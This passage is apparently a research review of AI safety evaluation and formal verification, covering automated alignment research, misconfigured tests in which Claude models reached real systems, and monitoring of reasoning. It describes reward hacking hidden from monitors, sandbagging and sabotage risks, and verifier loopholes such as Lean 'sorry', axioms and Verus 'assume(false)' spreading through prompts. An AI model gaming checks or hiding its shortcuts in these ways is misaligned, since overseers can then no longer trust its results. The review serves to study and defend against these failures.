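A safety test becomes part of training when its scores are used to choose which training method to keep. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent reads earlier research, chooses a method and tests it by training the target model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. It aims to raise the model's scores on several safety benchmarks, and it must preserve most of the model's general ability.

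The agents optimised their methods for those benchmarks, so a higher score on them is weak evidence of a safer model. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and on Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds multi-turn conversations with the target and another scores the transcripts. The improvements carried over to both, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

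The results are good evidence for the value of speed. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. A person who had to propose, run and check every experiment could not try nearly as many as the agents.

How strongly the audit confirms the result depends on its judge model. A judge that rates certain evasive answers as convincing would pass them in Petri too, just as the panels in the previous section passed them. The unused benchmark helps, but it may reward the same surface features as the other benchmarks. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

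### How well do models judge safety research?

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that a benchmark can measure. Much safety research, such as work on the risks of systems that nobody has built yet, has no such benchmark. Without one, someone has to judge whether a proposal is worth pursuing, and if models are to speed up this research too, they need to make that judgement well.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this with pairs of research proposals:

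1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals.
2. Experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

A human researcher would agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of them, where guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result is weak evidence that the model does better than guessing. It is stronger evidence that the model does worse than a human researcher would, although the 77% is also an estimate.

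The same model wrote both proposals in every pair, so a judge's preference for its own output cannot explain the low score. The filtering is a greater concern because it leaves only the pairs on which people were most sure. The benchmark therefore does not measure how a model would do on proposals that divide the experts. Agreement with experts also does not prove that a judgement is right, but no better standard is available for research whose value may take years to become clear.

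### Models in the test software

An evaluation can also fail because of the software used to run it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anyone who read the results as behaviour in a sealed simulation would have misunderstood them.

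Anthropic found three of the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. To save time, it relied on the agents to identify which transcripts to examine, and the search missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling records for METR, and the missed set contained the fourth incident.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. At one transcript a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all. Without a model, people reviewing records on this scale can usually read only a small sample, which would almost certainly miss four incidents among 481 million transcripts.

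The wider search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four successes are weak evidence of how many incidents such a search would miss. If the search had a 47% chance of finding each serious incident, it would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the detection rate could be as low as about one half. That estimate treats the four as a random sample, but they all came from one partner's tests, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider search.

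Planting known incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate, much as SoundnessBench plants counterexamples to test verifiers. The same method works when a model repairs test software. The developer can run the repaired software on a model known to misbehave and check whether the software still reports the misbehaviour.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows how easily faults in a safety evaluation can go unnoticed. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the tasks on which the model learns, for any that rewarded seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, which METR learned only through private correspondence. Anthropic staff then looked at the unscanned tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. If nobody had recorded the failures, a reader could have mistaken the missing results for clean ones.

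METR also learned privately of problems with the method of another experiment, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model probably does worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. The error here made the model look more dangerous, but an error that makes a model look safer may last longer, because people have less reason to recheck a reassuring result.

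A model could also do safety work badly on purpose. Two of the eight risks in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 are targeted sabotage, in which the model damages a particular piece of safety research, and *diffuse sandbagging*, in which it does such research slightly worse than it could across many tasks. A reviewer might find the fault in a sabotaged experiment, but diffuse sandbagging looks like ordinary poor work. METR agreed that targeted sabotage contributed little risk. It mostly agreed about diffuse sandbagging, but found significant problems in the reasoning.

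Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers later models and lists code reviews, isolated test environments and automated monitoring among the safeguards on internal use. Code reviews and isolation can catch a harmful change to test software, but they protect less against an analysis that is merely weaker than it should be.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a model writes that it will special-case the tests instead of fixing a program, a monitor can flag the shortcut even when the finished code looks normal. This evidence is useful only if training does not change what the model writes about its shortcuts.

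Google discovered what happens otherwise by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

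| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Shortcuts had probably become more common, but someone who counted the terms would have concluded that they had become much rarer. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently, and the 26% rise reflects the true increase, then by the end it took 126, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The terms dropped much more than that, which suggests that the reasoning also became less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

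In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from one pair of small runs.

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, and a shortcut earns 1, minus a penalty of 1 if the grader detects it. Suppose also that a grader that reads the model's reasoning catches 90% of the shortcuts mentioned there, but only 20% when it has to judge from the solution alone.

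| What the model does | Average reward if the grader reads the reasoning | Average reward if it sees only the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the grader reads the reasoning, the penalty discourages shortcuts that the model mentions there, but unmentioned shortcuts earn more reward than honest work, so training favours leaving them out of the reasoning. When the grader sees only the solution, shortcuts still earn more, but the model isn't penalised for mentioning them. Developers can then read about the shortcut and correct the task that rewards it. For honest work to earn the most in this example, developers would have to detect more than 40% of shortcuts from the solutions themselves.

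Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, developers must leave alone reasoning that they can see is bad, but the reasoning remains a source of evidence not directly shaped by a penalty.

The rewards used in training may influence a safety evaluation that the model helps produce. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations earn more reward on average, even after penalties, training can favour them. It can also favour *motivated reasoning*, which finds excuses for the rewarded action, even if the reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning. This can happen because the reasoning comes before the action, so training that strengthens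 the action also strengthens whatever reasoning led to it.

Baum argues from incentives, but an incentive to behave a certain way does not guarantee that training will produce that behaviour. METR did observe something similar in Opus 4.6, which often excused incomplete solutions in its reasoning as "directionally correct" and problems as "expected". METR took this as some evidence that the model tended to obscure what was happening from a monitor. Overconfidence would produce similar sentences, so this observation does not show which was the cause.

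Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning when asked to, and the more control a model has, the weaker its reasoning is as evidence. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that the benchmark that revealed this was created after Google released the model.

### Can a model describe its own behaviour?

Developers could also ask a model what it would do, which would be valuable for long tasks with many tools because these are expensive to test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such answers from nine models with the models' behaviour in nine evaluations, covering subjects such as bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning.

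Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school or university subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for all of them, so its predictions don't show in which subjects it is likely to abandon a correct answer.

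Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match with the measured rates and 0 means no relationship. They compared questions about the model itself with similar questions that did not depend on self-knowledge.

| Information provided | Model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
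| The model's record under other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. Averaging how other models behaved, without asking the model anything, gave a correlation of 0.53. The models' answers about themselves seem to draw mostly on what they have learned about how AI assistants generally behave.

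This average is hard to beat when all models behave alike, because self-knowledge can then add little. A test of whether agents break the policies they are given is more revealing, because models differ a great deal on it. Other models' behaviour did not help predict the results (−0.09), but the models' predictions about themselves reached only 0.11, even when they were given the test questions. The questions showed only the opening of a long interaction, so part of the difficulty may be forecasting how it would unfold.

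The only consistent effect of asking about the model itself was more flattering answers. For harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On one benchmark, self-reports based only on a description understated the measured rate by 42 points. Training that rewards a model for sounding safe could produce this bias. Errors in this direction matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is.

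Larger models did not describe themselves more accurately. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar cite other studies in which stated values predict behaviour in particular settings. A developer who wants to use self-descriptions would need to show that they predict the behaviour in question, which requires measuring that behaviour.

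### An outside review

In one section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. Claude may find real errors, but a favourable verdict has the same weaknesses as any other self-assessment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

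METR reviewed that rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

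A safety argument based on limited capabilities is hard to game in one sense, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe however it behaves and whatever it writes in its reasoning. But the argument weakens as models become more capable. If the evidence for it comes from capability tests, a model that underperforms on them would also make the argument look stronger than it is. METR criticised the Opus 4.6 report's argument from limited capabilities because its main evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomy was a small survey of Anthropic's staff.

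In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues checked Anthropic's argument more than the underlying evidence. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR then used extensive non-public data to examine the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning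 threshold.

Greater access creates another problem, because the public then has to trust the evaluator. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator is too friendly. METR's investigation of an earlier incident included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts it had used. If a language model did part of the analysis, outsiders would need those prompts to repeat it.

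## Can a language model write a system and a proof that others can check?

METR's reviewers relied on evidence that Anthropic shared with them, and the public relied on METR. A formal proof requires less trust, because anyone can run a proof checker on it without knowing who or what wrote it. Language models now write such proofs, sometimes for systems they designed themselves. A model that does both is an untrusted author, like the code producer in Necula and Lee's scheme, so it must not control the claim being proved or how the proof is checked.

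### A controller and certificate from a language model

LLM2Cert, the system that Cao, Song and colleagues compared with five earlier tools, asks a language model for a controller and a certificate, then tries to prove that they work:

1. The user supplies the equations of motion, the starting states, the unsafe states and any limits on the control actions.
2. The model proposes a controller and a certificate as explicit formulas.
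3. Ordinary software combines the user's problem with these formulas to produce a list of proof obligations.
4. The software tests the obligations at sampled states and rejects the proposal if it finds a violation.
5. Each obligation goes to SMT solvers or to Lean. If the solvers give no definite answer, the obligation goes to Lean, where the model tries to write a proof.
6. If an obligation fails or stays unproved, the model receives the counterexample or error messages and makes a new proposal, up to five in all.

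The model can replace its own formulas but cannot change the user's problem. When the task is to prove a region of attraction, for example, the model may choose a different level of V, but the region must still contain all the user's starting states. This rules out the empty claims described earlier.

### Four proof obligations

One of the benchmark problems has two state variables and two control actions, u₀ and u₁:

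dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and every state within 1 of the point (2, 2) is unsafe. Both control actions must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and B = 1 − x₁² − x₂².

B is a barrier function with the signs reversed. It is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside. The proposal produced four obligations.

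| Obligation | Why it holds | What proved it |
|---|---|---|
| The control actions stay between −1 and 1 | x/(1 + x²) always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 | The solver cvc5 |
| B ≥ 0 at every starting state | B is at least 0.64 there | The solver Z3 |
| B < 0 at every unsafe state | The nearest one is 1.83 from the origin, so B is at most −2.3 | The solver Z3 |
| dB/dt > 0 wherever B = 0 | dB/dt is at least 0.3 there | Lean |

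The system therefore starts inside the circle and cannot cross it, and every unsafe state is outside.

The solvers could not settle the last obligation because of the cosine. Z3 does not support cosines, dReal needs every variable to have finite bounds, and cvc5 reached its 30-second limit. The Lean proof starts by rewriting the rate of change as

dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²,

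where q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁². On the circle, x₁² and x₂² add up to 1 and neither exceeds 1. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², which makes at least 1 together. The product x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1. That leaves dB/dt ≥ 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The model needed three attempts to write this in Lean. It first used an incomplete name for a library theorem, then applied the suggested replacement incorrectly. It used Lean's error messages to write a version that passed.

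### Auditing the proof

Lean has features that would let a model appear to prove an obligation without proving it. A mathematician who wants to postpone part of a proof can write *sorry* in its place, and Lean will accept the rest with a warning. Lean also lets users declare an *axiom*, a statement that it takes as true without proof. If the model could declare the fourth obligation as an axiom, it could then prove the obligation in one line by citing that axiom.

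LLM2Cert lets the model write only the body of the proof and any helper theorems it needs, while the definitions, assumptions and statement stay fixed. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, including the hidden one behind *sorry*, its placeholder for a missing proof. The software rejects the proof if this list contains anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. To show that an obligation is false instead, the model must give an exact counterexample, which the software checks independently.

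The audit covers only the Lean proofs. For the systems that LLM2Cert verified, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations and Lean settled 43, so users have to trust the solvers as well. Users can sometimes avoid this by sending every obligation to Lean. When Cao and colleagues did so, Lean proved 64 of the 81 certificates completely, taking about 10 minutes for each on average. Solvers alone proved 59, in about 4 seconds each.

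### How often does it succeed?

The benchmark has 105 problems: 80 from earlier work, 11 harder versions of existing problems, and 14 new ones with five to ten state variables.

| Version of LLM2Cert | Earlier problems (80) | Harder versions (11) | New problems (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
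| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |

The version without feedback had solvers as well as Lean available, because Cao and colleagues reconstructed its score by counting the full system's successes that had needed no feedback. It did better than the two versions with only one kind of checker, so on the new problems, having both kinds seems to matter more than having several attempts.

Solvers and Lean are good at different problems. Among the 81 verified certificates, solvers proved all 41 for systems with polynomial equations, while Lean proved 30 of those. For the other 40, which involve functions such as cosines, solvers proved 18 and Lean proved 34.

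The quality of the feedback also matters. Cao and colleagues had the model retry 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed. It repaired one when it was told only that the proof had failed, 17 when it was given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when the messages also identified the type of error and suggested relevant theorems.

On the 51 problems that at least one of the five earlier tools could handle, LLM2Cert verified 40, while the earlier tools together verified 11 under the same exact conditions. A failure does not show that a system is unsafe. On 10 of the 24 unsolved problems, LLM2Cert ran out of time during the Lean work, and on another 6 it never produced a proposal that the software could read.

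### Sorting a list without sorting it

In LLM2Cert, the user supplies the claim, but many programmers would like a model to write that too. A verified program consists of code, a specification of what the code should do, and a proof that the code meets the specification. The specification usually consists of *preconditions*, which the input must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the output must then satisfy. A verifier checks that the code meets the specification, but it cannot check whether the specification describes what the programmer wants.

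Suppose a model has to write a sorting routine, and the only postcondition is that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The model can therefore supply a valid proof for a useless program. Adding conditions one at a time shows how much a specification has to cover.

| Postconditions | A wrong program that meets them |
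|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always return an empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Return a list of zeros of the right length |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and contains the same values | Turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

"Has the same elements as the input" therefore closes the gap only if the specification counts repeated elements.

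A model can also game preconditions. If no input can satisfy a precondition, such as one requiring a list whose length is less than zero, every program meets the specification. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer, so a verifier that does not require programs to finish may accept an infinite loop.

### Detecting weak specifications

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares three descriptions of the same program: the code, the formal specification and an English explanation. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, first checks that the code meets the specification. GPT-4 then rebuilds one description from another, in five combinations, and the system checks that each result matches the original. It compares specifications by formal proof, code by running five test inputs, and English explanations by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing.

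Clover was tested on 60 textbook programs and four deliberately wrong versions of each, all of which pass Dafny's own check. With up to ten attempts at each comparison, it accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues weakened the specification in 60 cases and left everything else alone. The most obvious test for a weak specification is to have GPT-4 write a program from the specification alone and compare it with the original. This caught only 16 of the 60 cases, because GPT-4 can often write the intended program even from a weak specification. Given only "the output is in order", it would probably write a normal sorting routine, which matches the original. In the reverse test, GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the English explanation, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the weak one. This test caught all 60 cases, since Dafny never managed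 to prove the two equivalent.

That test depends on the English explanation being right. When Sun and colleagues weakened the explanation as well, the test caught only 30 of 60 cases, though the six checks together still caught all of them. Also, nobody had optimised the wrong programs to pass. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooks missing information when it compares explanations. A model in training could learn to exploit this, as models learned to exploit the judges described earlier.

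People also write weak specifications. Clover rejected 9 of 33 suitable programs from an existing hand-written dataset. Six of the nine were faulty. Five had explanations that contradicted their preconditions, and one had a postcondition too weak to capture the task.

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, look for weak specifications by trying to exploit them. Their system uses Llama-3.1-70B to translate Dafny programs, including the specifications, into a form that Verus can check. Verus is a verifier for the widely used language Rust. Successful translations become examples in later prompts, so the system improves without any change to the model's weights. Three filters decide which translations to keep:

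- A list of rules rejects known loopholes, such as trivial preconditions and the statement *assume(false)*. This statement tells Verus to treat a falsehood as true, after which it can prove anything.
- A language model compares each translation with the original program and rejects those whose purpose or method differs.
- Another prompt asks the model for simple or trivial programs that meet the new specification, such as one that returns an empty list. If Verus accepts one of its 32 attempts, the system discards the translation.

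The last filter requests a program that cheats, so it avoids Clover's difficulty with well-meant guesses. The system collected 579 successful exploits and kept 247 translated programs, about 44% of the 562 it started with.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without the filters. The model first used *assume(false)* in a single program. That program passed Verus and became an example for later prompts, and soon the model was using the statement in every program, even though its weights were fixed. When the researchers blocked the statement, the model used trivial specifications and a setting that permits endless loops instead.

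The specification may still be weak even if no exploit appears in 32 attempts. It is more reliable to use a specification that the model cannot change. Cao and colleagues observe that most systems that use language models for theorem proving or program verification, including several from 2025 and 2026, start from a fixed formal statement. AlphaVerus was eventually tested this way too, on human-written specifications for 85 functions. With up to 256 attempts at each function, followed by a search for repairs, it produced verified programs for 33% of them.

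### Models that prove each answer

Verifying a program means proving a claim about all of its inputs at once, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead describes how to train a model to prove that each answer it gives is correct. The model receives a question x and gives an answer y. A verifier V, a fixed program that people write for the task, may then send the model further queries before accepting or rejecting y.

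V must be complete and sound, as in any interactive proof, but soundness here allows rare mistakes. If y is wrong, no prover can make V accept it with probability above s, the *soundness error*, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a description of how V works.

A model is *β-self-proving* if, with probability at least β, it answers a question drawn from a specified distribution and convinces V that the answer is correct. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

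Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. For 12 and 18 the answer is 6. The proof can be a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 1, for which

−1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 12 and 18. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No pair of numbers would make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 18, and 3 fails because it is not a sum of multiples of 12 and 18.

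Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to calculate greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. According to PaperNotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the model proved its answers 96% of the time. If an ordinary model is 96% accurate, the user can't tell which 4 answers in 100 are wrong. With a sound verifier, the user knows which 4 lack a proof and can try again or use another method.

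Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. One, *Transcript Learning*, trains the model to reproduce an honest prover's part in collected conversations where that prover convinced the verifier. If proofs are hard to find, it may be possible to start from a proof and construct the question. For example, the factors of p − 1 are normally hard to find for a large prime p, but one can multiply small primes together, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. If it is, the factors of p − 1 are already known.

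*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no such examples. The model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The model learns nothing until the verifier accepts one of its proofs, so Amit and colleagues suggest using Transcript Learning first. They prove that Transcript Learning succeeds with enough examples, but only under simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real networks.

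Training against the verifier does not weaken its guarantee, for the same reason that training against a sound SMT solver does not weaken the solver's. A soundness error of 1% stays at 1% per attempt, but someone who keeps asking until the verifier accepts has up to an 18% chance of being fooled within 20 attempts.

Amit and colleagues note that a similar training method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, is now widely used. The name can mislead when the reward comes from a handful of software tests, because a wrong program can pass them all. The guarantee for self-proving models does not apply in that case.

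### When the verifier learns too

Writing a sound verifier requires a precise definition of a correct answer, which many tasks lack. A *prover-verifier game* instead trains the verifier along with the prover. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when the correct answer is "no", while the verifier earns a reward for being right. The verifier can therefore use the prover's messages only if it learns to check them.

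Whether this works depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues looked for *equilibria*, stable outcomes from which neither side gains by changing its strategy:

- If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information, so the verifier learns nothing from them.
- If the verifier sees the particular question before choosing its strategy, it can simply memorise the answer and never learns to check anything.
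- If both choose at the same time, a sound method of checking is one stable outcome, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.
- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every stable outcome is a sound and complete method of checking.

The last arrangement resembles a self-proving model, whose verifier is also fixed before the prover responds. In practice, Anil and colleagues trained both networks in alternation, which corresponds to the prover and verifier choosing at the same time. They then tested whether the verifier had become reliable.

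In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign hidden in an image of 100 coloured squares. It could examine only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence, because the verifier might have learned to recognise some habit of that prover. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. For comparison, they also attacked a verifier that had been trained with a prover trained always to help.

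| How the verifier was trained | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, stronger prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a prover that always argues "yes" | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| With a helpful prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for false claims are labelled "precision" (the share of accepted claims that are true) in the paper's tables, but "specificity" (the share of false claims rejected) in the captions. Specificity fits the results, because a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero.

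The comparison shows that a verifier co-trained only with helpful provers may look perfect and still accept every false claim from an unhelpful one. The better result is also limited, because the tasks were tiny and, as Anil and colleagues point out, their attacks may have missed some false proofs.

Amit and colleagues cite a later study, by Kirchner and others in 2024, that used such games to make language models' answers easier for people to follow. This makes the answers easier to check, but the person or model checking them may still accept wrong ones.

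*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies what can be guaranteed about learned verifiers that check written reasoning. A verifier trained on typical reasoning may fail on unusual reasoning, so the paper gives conditions for learning one that works on any reasoning, however misleading. The problems must come from the same distribution as in training. In the stronger form of this guarantee, the verifier must reject a solution at its first wrong step.

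*Verify to Amplify* (2026) allows the models that write the reasoning to adapt to the verifier's earlier decisions. It assumes that whenever the steps so far are correct, at least one of these models has some chance of producing a correct next step. A verifier that checks each step can then greatly improve the results. Suppose a model gets each step of a 10-step solution right half the time. Its chance of getting all 10 right is about 0.1%. With a perfect verifier and up to 10 attempts at each step, the chance rises to about 99%. Training such a verifier requires a trusted source of correct verdicts, so people still have to decide what counts as a correct step.

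### Which safety claims can be written formally?

The methods in this section differ most in how far their guarantees reach and in what people have to trust.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Cert | Every state in the user's problem | The equations, the unsafe set, the solvers and Lean |
| Verified program, specification written by people | Every permitted input | The specification and the verifier |
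| Verified program, specification written by a model | Every permitted input, but perhaps for the wrong claim | The verifier and the filters for weak specifications |
| Self-proving model | Every question and every prover | The verifier's code and the human proof that it is sound |
| Learned verifier | Attacks that researchers tried, or problems like those in training | The training data and the source of correct verdicts |

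A problem can be very hard to solve and still have a proof that others can check, provided someone has first defined the correct answer. Amit and colleagues point out that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes extremely long.

Physical limits and the behaviour of ordinary software are often easy to define. A specification can require a vehicle to stay within a boundary or a program to leave certain files alone. Sun and colleagues cite work in which language models write settings for network routers and a verifier checks them. A similar check might have caught the error in the cybersecurity tests described earlier, where Claude was supposed to have no internet access. "No connection leads from this machine to the open internet" is a precise claim about a network, and it does not depend on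 how the model behaves.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* describes a "proof of inference", which certifies that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. An outside evaluator could use this to confirm that a company had tested the model it named, but it would not show that the output was safe.

A proof can sometimes cover part of a language model. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) examines small trained components that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. It proves that, under stated conditions, all 23 components that learned the task answer correctly for chains of any length. Lean has checked nine of the proofs. The method also rejected five components that had failed to learn the task. One of these had answered 3,000 random test cases correctly when allowed to run until it settled. In actual use, the model reads the component's answer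 sooner, when it is often still wrong. The proofs assume that the rest of the model passes the statements to the component correctly, which the researchers could measure but not prove.

Claims such as "this model does not deceive its users" are much harder to prove, because deception has no agreed formal definition. A developer could prove something simpler, such as that the model never produces an output from a list of forbidden ones. That specification would have the same weakness as "the output is in order", because a model that never answers would meet it.
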